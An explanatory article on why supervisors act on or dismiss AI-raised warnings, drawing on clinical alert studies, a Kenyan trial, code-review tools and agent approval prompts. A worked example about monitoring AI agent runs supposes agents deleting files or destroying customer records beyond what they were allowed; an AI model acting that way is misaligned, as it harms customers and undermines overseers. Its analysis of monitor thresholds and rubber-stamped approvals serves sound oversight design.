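# Why supervisors act on some AI-raised warnings and ignore others

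## What an AI-raised warning is and what a supervisor can do with it

An AI-raised warning is a message from an AI system to a person that something may be wrong and may need action. Hospitals use such warnings to catch unsuitable prescriptions, software teams to catch faulty code, and companies that run chatbots to find customers who may be planning violence. The AI system usually cannot settle the matter itself, so a supervisor decides whether to act on the warning or dismiss it. The supervisor is whoever has the authority to make that decision, such as a manager, clinician, operator, reviewer or developer. Supervisors can make a mistake by acting on a false warning or by ignoring a correct one.

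*Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on 213 outpatient prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital. The model compared each prescription with the drugs' package inserts. When it found an apparent fault, it wrote a note describing the problem, the supporting evidence and a recommended action. One of two junior pharmacists then read the note and accepted, revised or dismissed it. Most of the real faults were drugs that did not fit the recorded diagnosis. The study used existing records, so the reviews did not affect anyone's treatment.

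### From detection to action

Before a note like this can change anything, the model has to detect the fault, and the pharmacist has to notice the note, understand it, judge whether it is right and act on it. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes a similar chain for warning signs and product labels. A message passes from a source through a channel to a receiver, whose attention, comprehension, beliefs and motivation affect whether it changes behaviour, and a failure at one stage can stop all the later ones.

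In the prescription study, the model flagged all 62 prescriptions that senior pharmacists had classed as inappropriate. But the sample contained no significant drug interactions, so the study could not show whether the model would catch one.

The human steps fail in more varied ways. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia about the alerts in their hospitals' record systems. One doctor sometimes failed to notice alerts because they had become "just part of the furniture". Another recognised them by type and closed them without reading further ("it's an ECG one, cancel"). A third had read a particular alert properly once and then relied on remembering that it was irrelevant, even after forgetting which drugs it named. Some doctors did not know the correct response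 and picked whatever option made sense.

Hospital researchers use the terms "alarm fatigue" and "alert fatigue" for a weaker or slower response to warnings after exposure to many, especially useless ones. It is harder to spot than it sounds. Many of the doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed did not feel fatigued by alerts they could recognise and close at a glance, and some found even these alerts useful because they made them think for a moment.

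A supervisor may judge a warning correctly and still not act on it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight of AI systems, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) ask whether the person has the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and whether any intervention is practical at that moment. A pharmacist may agree that a dose is too high but lack the authority to change it, or be unable to reach the doctor who can.

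The supervisor's part begins once an AI system raises a warning. Separate research covers whether the system detects a problem and reports it. The system's silence can also affect how carefully people check for problems themselves. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is responding when the system warns, from reliance, which is staying at ease when it is silent. Liu and colleagues caution that busy pharmacists may come to check unflagged prescriptions less carefully.

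### Right and wrong responses

A supervisor acts on a warning by changing a decision or opening an inquiry because of it. Clicking to acknowledge it does not count. A supervisor dismisses a warning by seeing it and going on as before, whether or not that was the right choice. Hospital researchers usually call this an override. A false alarm is a warning raised when there is no real problem, and a miss is a real problem that the AI does not warn about.

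A warning can be right or wrong, and a supervisor can act on it or dismiss it, so there are four possible outcomes. The prescription study gives a number for each, based on the 77 warnings the model produced.

| | Supervisor acts | Supervisor dismisses |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning is right (62)** | Catches a real problem: 61 | Error, lets a real problem through: 1 |
| **Warning is wrong (15)** | Error, makes a needless objection: 5 | Filters out a false alarm: 10 |

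The pharmacists accepted 86% of the warnings and made six errors. They would have made 15 errors by accepting every warning and 62 by dismissing every one. They could easily have accepted more warnings, but the results would probably have been worse. A hospital should want its pharmacists to tell valid warnings from false ones, but wrongly accepting a warning and wrongly dismissing one are rarely equally serious. Letting one dangerous prescription through may matter more than making many needless phone calls to doctors.

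Some of the five wrongly accepted warnings probably only looked like automation bias, which is accepting a machine's output without enough checking. When the senior pharmacists reviewed the disputed cases again, this time knowing that reviewers in the study had flagged them, they reclassified three prescriptions as inappropriate. The pharmacists working with the model had already marked all three, so they had been right to accept those warnings. Whether a warning is classed as right or wrong therefore depends on the judgment of experts, who can make mistakes.

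How often a warning deserves action also depends on where the system is used. The share of warnings that are correct, called the positive predictive value (PPV), was 62 out of 77 here, or about 81%. PPV depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the problem is present. This sample had a high base rate of 29%. Liu and colleagues calculate that the same model would have a PPV of only about 35% in a clinic where 5% of prescriptions had something wrong with them. A pharmacist there who accepted every warning would mostly be accepting false alarms.

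Some hospital systems do far worse than that. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that reviewers who checked the medical records found only 7.3% of one medication-alert system's alerts clinically appropriate. Physicians can be right to dismiss most alerts and still miss many that they should act on. In this system, they responded inappropriately to just 6% of alerts, but nearly two-thirds of those responses were to appropriate alerts. Because so few alerts were appropriate, this means that physicians responded wrongly to roughly half of the appropriate ones.

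### Alerts, critiques and requests for approval

AI systems send supervisors several sorts of message, and they do not all call for the same work.

An alert from a detector means that a case has matched a pattern. The supervisor must decide whether the match matters and how to respond. In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, flagged the account of a user who went on to kill eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote that human reviewers examined the case and the company banned the account. It did not tell the police, because it had not identified credible and imminent planning. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen employees debated whether to act. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI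 execs put image ahead of safety*, reported on lawsuits alleging that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this.

OpenAI's staff acted on the alert by opening an inquiry and closing the account, but they decided it did not justify calling the police. Whether a supervisor "acted" on a warning therefore depends on which action is meant. The criteria for acting on the same warning can also change. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under its newer, more flexible criteria.

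A written concern or critique gives reasons, so the supervisor has to follow the argument, check it against the code or the patient, and decide whether it holds. The prescription notes were warnings of this kind, as are the comments a language model gives clinicians in some Kenyan clinics. The largest set of examples comes from software. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied CodeRabbit, an AI tool that comments on proposed changes to programs. Of the 31,073 comments that drew a reply, developers accepted 36.4%, discussed 7.3% and rejected 56.3%. They rejected comments mostly because they were invalid (for example, false positives or repeats of something already done) or didn't fit the way the project wrote its code. Only about 9% of the comments collected drew a reply, and developers may well fix a fault without writing back. The data also end in September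 2025, so they describe older models.

Checking a critique takes effort, and other people may depend on the result. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 56% of developers reported dismissing or flagging inaccurate AI comments and 51% reported endorsing accurate ones, partly to manage how the code's authors saw them. Reviewers who endorse a comment in effect vouch for it. Forty-six percent of developers worried that overreliance on AI was making reviews shallower.

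An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, may have to request approval before it takes certain steps. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally did so by default before running commands or modifying files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Approval lets the agent continue, so a supervisor who approves a dangerous step has in effect dismissed a warning, while one who refuses or investigates it has acted on the warning. The type of step triggers the request, whether or not anything is wrong, and most requests deserve approval.

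That makes approval rates hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits. The 97% could reflect careless clicking or just many harmless commands. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned provides clearer evidence. It swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic published the result to support replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers also had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, but the failure rate is too high for that alone to explain it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue from fieldwork in a biology laboratory that an approval prompt only looks like supervision unless users understand the agent's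 limits, can see what it is doing, can control it, and can step in before the damage is done.

### Three bodies of research

Management researchers study voice endorsement, a manager's support for a concern or suggestion that a subordinate has raised. Wang, Xu and Li (2023), in *Antecedents of voice endorsement*, reviewed 53 articles and grouped the influences on it under the person speaking, the idea, the context and its noise, the channel, and the manager who receives it. Each of these has a rough equivalent when the speaker is an AI system. But a manager listening to an employee may consider that person's motives, their career and the years the two have worked together. A language model has no career to risk by speaking up, and it can comment on every prescription in the building, which no employee does. A manager can also endorse a concern without acting on it, and the concern may be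 mistaken.

Persuasion researchers measure how far a message changes what people believe or intend, typically by varying the quality or source of an argument that participants read or hear. They distinguish heuristic processing, judging a message by simple cues such as who sent it, from systematic processing, judging it by its arguments and evidence. One such cue is source credibility, or how expert and trustworthy the receiver thinks the sender is. *Can users trust AI doctors?* applies this idea to medical chatbots and divides credibility into perceived honesty and perceived ability. Honesty is harder to apply to a machine than ability, since people often judge it by what a speaker stands to gain. The study also measures intention to follow advice, but a supervisor who intends to act on a warning still has to do it, perhaps when it is the hundredth that week and other work is waiting.

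Research on alarm response comes closest to measuring behaviour, because it records whether clinicians, pilots and plant operators respond to an alarm, how quickly they respond, and how often they override it. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a systematic review in which override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%, and the share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. In the paper's own study of a machine-learning system in a Taiwanese hospital, physicians accepted the system's recommendations for 56.55% of the prescriptions it flagged, but accepting could mean adding a missing diagnosis to the patient's record and leaving the drug unchanged. Much of the older work in this field concerns simple alarms, such as a tone, a light or a fixed rule about two drugs, which give the same signal every time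 without giving reasons. A language model can give reasons for its warning, and those reasons may be convincing even when the warning is wrong.

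## Measuring whether warnings are acted on, and whether that was right

Hospitals usually measure the response to their alerts by the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) reports rates above 90% in some systems. A rate that high isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness, because the right rate depends on how many of the alerts deserve action. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) found an override rate of 92.9% in a Korean emergency department where only 7.3% of medication alerts were appropriate. Physicians there wrongly dismissed 15 of the 28 appropriate alerts in the sample. If they had acted on all 28 and dismissed the other 354, the override rate would still have been 92.7%.

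### Why override rates mislead

Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, advise against relying on a single override rate. An override may mean that the alert repeats an earlier one, that the clinician knows of an exception, or that the alert goes off too readily. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that misfires because of its design. It reminds doctors to check which medicines a newly admitted patient was taking at home, but it goes off if a doctor opens the task before the pharmacists have finished their part. The doctor is then right to close it.

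Acceptances are no easier to count. Park and colleagues drew 182 of their 382 alerts from those that the computer log recorded as accepted, meaning that the physician had dropped the order. The medical records showed that many physicians had deleted the order and then entered the same prescription again within 48 hours. When the researchers counted these cases as overrides, they reclassified at least 155 of the 182 "accepted" alerts. About 7% of alerts were appropriate whether the log recorded an override or an acceptance, so the log did not indicate the quality of the alerts either. An earlier study by the same group, using logs alone, had put the hospital's override rate at 61.9%. The later study's higher rate may partly have other causes, because the hospital had changed its drug database and the study chose drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode.

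Doctors who click "accept" on an alert may still not act on it. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, followed 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with chronic kidney disease. Clicking "accept" put the suggested orders in a basket, and the doctor still had to sign them. Doctors placed an order for a routine blood test after 28.2% of the alerts but signed only 32.5% of those orders, so about 9% of the alerts led to a signed test order in this way. Counting clicks would have given a figure about three times as high. A signed order may also be a mistake. In four cases, a patient told the doctor about an order that the doctor had apparently signed in error. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial*, written for a machine-learning alert about overdose risk, separately measures the orders that doctors select but leave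 unsigned.

### Expert reviews of overrides

A better approach is to have experts read the patient's record and judge whether the override was appropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of overrides. The share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts, from 27% to 87.5% for alerts about kidney function, and from 0% to 95% for alerts about drug interactions.

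Some of this spread comes from the choice of cases. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts in primary care and found 68.2% appropriate, but it took them from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reviewed 289 overrides of kidney-related alerts and found 29.4% appropriate, mostly because the patient's kidney function had dipped temporarily. Of the 584 prescribers who triggered these alerts, 40 accounted for almost half of the alerts and overrode 90.5% of theirs, so an average for that system mainly describes a small group.

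The share of overrides that experts approve can also mislead, because it leaves out how often clinicians override alerts. In one intensive-care study in Poly and colleagues' review, clinicians overrode 97.1% of kidney alerts, and experts approved 87.5% of the overrides they examined. Clinicians overrode only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, and experts approved 14.3% of those overrides. Multiplying the figures suggests that clinicians wrongly overrode roughly 12% of the kidney alerts and 2% of the alerts about older patients, even though experts approved a much smaller share of overrides in the second group.

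### How to audit a warning channel

McCoy, Thomas and colleagues (2015) point out in *Clinical Decision Support Alert Appropriateness* that most studies have judged only overrides. Such studies cannot detect when a supervisor acts on a false alarm. A fuller audit also covers accepted warnings and takes six steps.

1. Define "acting" before looking at any results. The definition should settle how to count partial responses, deferrals and decisions that the supervisor later reverses.
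2. Draw random samples of accepted and dismissed warnings, spread across supervisors as well as types of warning. If the samples are out of proportion to the real totals, weight the results to correct for this.
3. Ask at least two experts to rate each warning independently as right, wrong or undecidable. They should agree on criteria beforehand and should not yet see what the supervisor did.
4. Ask them to rate each response, given what the supervisor could have known at the time.
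5. Enter the counts in a two-by-two table, keep the undecidable cases apart, and record how often the experts agreed.
6. Report two error rates. One is the share of right warnings that supervisors wrongly dismissed, and the other is the share of wrong warnings that they wrongly acted on.

In Park and colleagues' sample, physicians wrongly dismissed 15 of 28 appropriate alerts (54%) and wrongly acted on 8 of 348 inappropriate ones (2%). These counts exclude six undecidable responses. The Chinese pharmacists who worked with a language model made the opposite error, wrongly dismissing 2% of correct warnings and wrongly accepting 33% of incorrect ones. In both studies, about 92% of all responses were right. A hospital that looked only at this figure would not know whether its staff needed to be more willing to act or more sceptical.

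The audit also has to include enough appropriate alerts to estimate how often they are wrongly dismissed. With only 28 appropriate alerts in the Korean department, the true rate there could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 70%. When 7.3% of alerts are appropriate, finding 100 appropriate ones requires reviewing nearly 1,400 alerts.

### The audit applied to a Kenyan trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, published the most informative test so far of how clinicians respond to written warnings from a language model. The trial, which appeared in *Nature Medicine*, took place in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi run by Penda Health, a private company. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, treat most patients there. OpenAI's GPT-4o, since overtaken by much stronger models, read the officers' notes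 during the consultation. It showed a green signal if it found no issue, yellow for minor issues and red for critical concerns, with written advice. Officers could follow the advice, change it or ignore it. (An earlier rollout, the subject of *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), tracked the share of visits "left in red".)

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated the advice in 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers had followed 195 of the warnings fully, 573 partly and 232 not at all. The panel considered 284 of these decisions justified and 716 unjustified. The paper's flow diagram gives the breakdown.

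| Panel's rating | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Advice neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Advice unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| Decision justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |
| Decision not justified | 15 | 487 | 214 | 716 |

Officers wrongly ignored between 20% and 22% of the sound warnings. This is a range because the diagram gives only totals and does not link the rating of the advice to the rating of the decision in each case. Officers ignored 206 sound warnings, and the panel excused only 18 of all the decisions to ignore a warning, so it must have counted at least 188 of the 206 as errors.

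The supervisors could tell unsafe warnings from sound ones to some extent, since they ignored 40% of the unsafe warnings and 22% of the sound ones. But they were about as likely to fully follow an unsafe warning (21%) as a sound one (20%). Both comparisons are imprecise because there were only 42 unsafe warnings.

Partial responses affect these results most. An officer might, for example, drop an unnecessary antibiotic as advised but not order the recommended test. Officers acted on 78% of the sound warnings if any such change counts as acting, but on 20% if only full adherence counts. The panel took a strict view and found 487 of the 573 partial responses unjustified. These make up more than two-thirds of its 716 adverse verdicts, so it would be wrong to report that officers ignored 716 warnings.

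"Sound" is a weaker test than "right". The panel rated whether the advice was safe and appropriate, and advice can be both even if the officer made no serious mistake. A review of red warnings also could not count the mistakes the model missed.

### Whether ignored warnings harmed patients

Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

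After adjustment for the officer and the clinic, the odds ratio was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. A ratio below 1 favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the result is consistent with a modest benefit, no effect or a slight harm. The raw percentages favour the group without the tool, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and 9% of those in the other.

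The trial cannot show whether the tool would have helped patients if officers had acted on its warnings. The trial assigned the tool to officers at random, but the officers chose which warnings to ignore. They may have ignored more of them when a patient was clearly recovering, or when a case was complicated and the waiting room was full. Patients whose warnings were ignored could therefore do better or worse than others for reasons unrelated to the warning.

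The main comparison also included patients for whom the model had raised no red warning, which would dilute any effect of ignoring a warning. The researchers had planned for enough patients to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. Later simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Two weeks is also too short to see the results of untreated high blood pressure, for example.

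Officers with the tool wrote better notes, and their odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high as those of officers without it. But the interface let them copy the model's suggestions into the record, so some of the better notes may not reflect different treatment. There was no clear difference in correct antibiotic use or incorrect malaria prescriptions, although spending on antibiotics was slightly lower with the tool.

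### How far to trust the experts

The panel faulted 72% of the decisions it reviewed, but treatment failed for only about 2% of patients in the trial. Both figures can be correct because many common illnesses clear up even after poor treatment, so an officer can fall short of the panel's standard without harming anyone. An audit of this kind measures the quality of decisions, so its error rates don't show how many patients were harmed.

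There is some evidence that expert verdicts are associated with harm. Five of the 23 studies in Poly and colleagues' review examined injuries from drugs, and all five reported that these injuries increased with inappropriate overrides. The studies were observational, though, and sicker patients may have had more of both.

Experts also disagree with one another. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Poly and colleagues found values from 0.79 to 0.97. In the Korean study, kappa was only 0.47 for whether an alert was appropriate and 0.28 for whether the physician's response was. The three reviewers settled their differences by discussion, but the study's error rates are still less certain than the counts suggest. High agreement doesn't guarantee that the judgments are right, because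 two pharmacists applying the same detailed rulebook will tend to agree even if the rule is bad.

Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) note in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* that reviewers working from medical records cannot take account of information that nobody wrote down. If a doctor dismissed an alert because of something the patient said but didn't record it, the reviewer will see only an unexplained override.

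A well-argued AI warning can also sway the expert who is supposed to judge it. The senior pharmacists in the Chinese study who reclassified three flagged prescriptions may have noticed real faults they had missed, or they may have deferred to the flag. Agweyu and colleagues hid the model's output from the panel judging treatment failure, but the panel had to read the advice to rate it. An auditor could guard against this by having some experts first assess the case without the warning, then comparing their verdicts with those of experts who saw it.

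### Logging warnings without showing them

Even a perfect audit cannot show that a warning changed anything, since the supervisor might have done the same without it. To find out, an organisation can run the system for everyone but show the warnings to only some supervisors, logging the hidden warnings and checking what happened in those cases.

In Samal and colleagues' blood-pressure trial, one randomly chosen group of doctors saw the alerts, while for the rest the alerts were triggered but not displayed. Doctors who saw the alerts signed orders in line with the recommendation 49.9% of the time, compared with 34.6% for those who did not, so the alerts raised the rate by about 15 percentage points. Roughly seven in ten of the matching orders in the first group would probably have happened anyway, but an ordinary acceptance rate would have counted them as responses to the alert.

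The comparison also showed that the alerts were more effective than doctors' recorded responses suggested. Doctors overrode 59.6% of the alerts and signed few of the orders offered inside them, but they were evidently still influenced and placed many of their orders elsewhere in the record system. Their patients' blood pressure also fell by significantly more than in the comparison group.

The Kenyan trial lacked this kind of comparison because the tool was off in the control group. If it had run silently there, the researchers could have compared the patients in each group who triggered a red warning. They could then have measured how often officers corrected the problem unprompted, and whether showing the warning reduced treatment failures among these patients. This would still not have isolated the effect of ignoring a warning, but it would have excluded the many patients who triggered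 none.

It is usually better to randomise supervisors than individual warnings. A clinician who sees a warning about one patient may remember it when treating the next, which is why Agweyu and colleagues assigned each officer to a single group. The organisation must also make sure that hidden warnings stay hidden. In the Kenyan trial, a configuration error briefly gave some control-group officers access to the tool. With language models, a visible warning may also change what the supervisor types, and so change the warnings that follow. Comparing only the first warning in each case avoids most of this problem.

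Silent logging suits a new type of warning whose value is uncertain. Hiding a warning of immediate danger is much harder to defend when the system that raised it is already known to be accurate. In those cases, an organisation could have a separate reviewer read the hidden warnings as they arrive and step in when necessary.

### Asking people what they would do

Surveys are cheaper than audits or trials, but they measure what people expect to do. For *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) gave 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital eight scenarios and asked how likely they were to override, dismiss or modify the AI's recommendation. Alert fatigue had the strongest association with an intention to override. The researchers had no logs to check the nurses' answers against what they did in practice.

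The link with fatigue may arise partly because the questions overlap. One item on the fatigue questionnaire was "I find myself dismissing on-screen alerts without fully reading them", and nurses who agree with that will tend to predict that they would dismiss the alerts in the scenarios. A high score is also not necessarily bad. In one scenario the AI flags a stable patient as high-risk, and a nurse who has just examined the patient might be right to carry on.

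Clinicians' promises are unreliable even when they concern the patient in front of them. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* checked 121 cases in which a clinician had overridden a drug-interaction alert with a promise to "monitor as recommended". According to the records, the monitoring took place in only 35.5% of them. This is a problem for audits because "will monitor" is among clinicians' most common reasons for an override, and many reviewers accept it as a good one. In the blood-pressure trial, doctors answered 22.7% of all alerts with a promise to repeat the measurement. An auditor should look for the repeat measurement before counting such a dismissal as sound.

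## Setting how readily the AI warns

An AI system that watches for problems usually gives each case a score and warns when the score passes a threshold. Whoever runs the system can normally change that threshold. A lower threshold catches more real problems but also raises more false alarms. A language model that writes its warnings as comments may have no visible score, but its instructions have a similar effect. Telling it to mention anything unusual will produce more warnings than telling it to report only faults serious enough to stop the work.

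The threshold also affects how supervisors behave, because people tend to respond to fewer warnings when most are false. An organisation can therefore sometimes catch more problems by setting the AI to warn less often.

### Why most warnings about rare problems are false

Three quantities determine the PPV, the share of warnings that are correct. The base rate (b) is the share of all cases that contain a real problem. The hit rate (h) is the share of those problems that trigger a warning, and the false-alarm rate (f) is the share of harmless cases that trigger one anyway. True warnings therefore make up b × h of all cases and false alarms make up (1 − b) × f, which gives:

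PPV = (b × h) / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a company's AI agents complete 10,000 runs a day, and 0.5% of the runs contain a real problem, such as an agent deleting files it should have left alone. That makes 50 problem runs and 9,950 harmless ones a day. The company uses a monitor to check the runs and can choose between two settings for it.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
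| Hit rate | 90% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 0.5% |
| True warnings per day | 45 | 35 |
| False alarms per day | about 498 | about 50 |
| Problems missed per day | 5 | 15 |
| PPV | about 8% | about 41% |

The sensitive setting has a low PPV because its 5% false-alarm rate applies to 9,950 runs, while its 90% hit rate applies to only 50. Even a perfect hit rate would raise its PPV only to about 9%. The strict setting has a higher PPV because its false-alarm rate is a tenth as high. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) notes that danger detectors often have a low PPV even when they are very sensitive and their thresholds are very strict.

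PPV also falls when the agents improve. If only 0.1% of runs went wrong, the strict setting would give 7 true warnings and about 50 false ones a day, a PPV of 12%. The monitor would be as good as before, but its supervisors would probably think it had got worse.

The extra warnings are less reliable than the average PPV suggests. If the two settings are two thresholds on the same score, the sensitive one gives all the strict one's warnings and about 458 more. Only 10 of those 458 (about 2%) are true, so supervisors would have to check about 46 of them to find one more real problem.

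### PPVs in hospitals and software

Hospital alarms are often wrong. *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology* (Mamdani, Walker and colleagues, 2026) cites an intensive-care study in which staff faced an average of 45.5 alarms per patient per hour. The positive predictive value (PPV), or share of alarms that were correct, was 36.2% for all medical devices and 7.6% for infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs into a vein. The AI systems described in earlier sections have higher PPVs, but those figures use different definitions of a correct warning.

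| Warnings | Share right | What counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Medication alerts, Korean emergency department | 7.3% | Reviewers found the alert clinically appropriate |
| Infusion-pump alarms, intensive care | 7.6% | PPV cited by Mamdani and colleagues |
| All device alarms, intensive care | 36.2% | PPV cited by Mamdani and colleagues |
| AI comments on program changes | 36.4% | Developers who replied accepted the comment |
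| Language-model notes on prescriptions, China | 81% | Senior pharmacists found a fault |
| Language-model red warnings, Kenya | 92% | Physicians rated the advice safe and appropriate |

The two highest figures need the most caution, because the Chinese sample had a high base rate and the Kenyan physicians rated only the advice.

AI alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, depend on the base rate in the same way. An alert that catches 80% of sepsis cases and goes off for 5% of other patients would have a PPV of 64% in a unit where 10% of patients have sepsis, but only 14% on a ward where 1% do. A hospital that tests an alert in intensive care, where sepsis is more common, and then installs it everywhere should expect most of its staff to see a much larger share of false alarms than in the test.

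Continuous monitoring creates more opportunities for false alarms. A sepsis alert that rescores every patient each hour has 72 chances to go off during a three-day stay. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% an hour, about 30% of patients without sepsis would set it off at least once, assuming the errors were independent. Errors are rarely independent, since one hour's readings resemble the next, so the true figure would probably be lower. False alarms accumulate in the same way when a monitor checks every step of an agent's run. Buyers can't interpret a quoted false-alarm rate without knowing whether it is per patient, per hour, per run or per step.

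Shaw, Shaw and Janes (2026), in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, reviewed 67 studies of devices that track patients continuously. The devices consistently helped staff recognise deterioration earlier, but their effects on length of stay and transfers to intensive care were mixed, and alarm overload was a recurring problem. Earlier detection benefits patients only if staff respond to it, and nurses may not respond when they are overloaded with alarms.

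### When a supervisor is right to dismiss a warning

A low PPV does not by itself justify ignoring a warning. The decision also depends on what a mistake would cost. A supervisor should check a warning only if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the problem is real, L is the loss that checking would prevent, and C is the cost of checking. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, describe a similar calculation for operators who have to decide whether to obey an alarm.

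Suppose that checking a warning about an agent takes a developer 15 minutes and costs the company $20. Under the sensitive setting, where p is about 8%, a check is worthwhile if it would prevent a loss of more than about $240, compared with about $48 under the strict setting. If the warning concerns a computing job that would waste $100, the developer should dismiss it under the sensitive setting and check it under the strict one. If an agent may be about to destroy a customer's records at a cost of $50,000, the developer should check under either setting, because even a one in 2,500 chance of that loss would justify the check.

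The rule also helps the company choose the threshold. It should judge the 458 extra warnings by their own PPV of 2%, so checking them pays only if each real problem would cost more than about $900. Using the sensitive setting's average PPV of 8% would make them look nearly four times as valuable as they are.

The value of p should reflect everything the supervisor knows about the case, so a developer who can see that the agent was working on a disposable copy may reasonably ignore a warning that would otherwise need checking. L should include only losses that a check can still prevent. If the files are already gone and no backup exists, checking the warning may help prevent another accident but will not recover them. C includes the other work that the supervisor leaves undone while checking.

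An organisation can use the rule to separate reasonable neglect from error. If a whole class of warnings fails the test, supervisors are right to dismiss them, and the organisation should change the threshold or drop the warning rather than retrain the supervisors. If the warnings pass the test and supervisors still dismiss them, the supervisors are making an error, which may come from a bad estimate of p. With a PPV of 8%, a run of 20 warnings has about a 19% chance of containing only false ones, and a supervisor who has just seen such a run could easily conclude that the monitor never finds anything.

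People can also apply the rule honestly and reach different answers. The supervisor spends the 15 minutes, but the loss may fall on a customer or another department. A dismissal that makes sense for the supervisor may then be a mistake for the organisation.

Sometimes the supervisor has no way to check a warning. Manzey and colleagues recommend that if missing a problem would be far worse than answering a false alarm, operators should be required to respond to every alarm, as airline pilots usually are with collision-avoidance alerts. If alarms are right more than half the time, they suggest automating the response, because operators would follow nearly all alarms anyway. For AI agents, automation may make sense even when warnings are right less often than that. Pausing a run for a few minutes often does little harm, so a company could pause runs automatically on a warning and let the supervisor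 decide whether to continue.

### How people respond when many warnings are false

If the supervisor cannot tell true warnings from false ones in the same class, the rule favours answering all or none of them. Many people instead answer only some. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% took an all-or-none approach.

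Matching the response rate to the share of true alarms is a poor strategy when supervisors can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 30% of alarms are true, ignoring all of them is right 70% of the time. Responding to a random 30% is right only 58% of the time, because most of the responses go to false alarms and most of the true alarms go unanswered.

In the worked example, matching would reverse the ranking of the two settings. Under the sensitive setting, supervisors would act on about 8% of the 45 true warnings, or about 4 a day. Under the strict setting, they would act on about 41% of the 35 true warnings, or about 14 a day. Counting both true and false warnings, they would answer a similar number under each setting (45 and 35 a day), but nearly all of those answered under the sensitive setting would be false alarms.

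This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, because the lowest PPV that Bliss and colleagues tested was 25%, and supervisors who read a warning's reasons should do better than picking at random. It does show that the sensitive setting catches more problems only if supervisors act on its true warnings at least 78% as often as they act on the strict setting's true warnings.

Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of PPVs in four experiments with 256 participants, who ran a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system inspected containers while the participants worked on another task. The system always caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers changed only the base rate of faulty containers, which moved the PPV from 10% to 90%.

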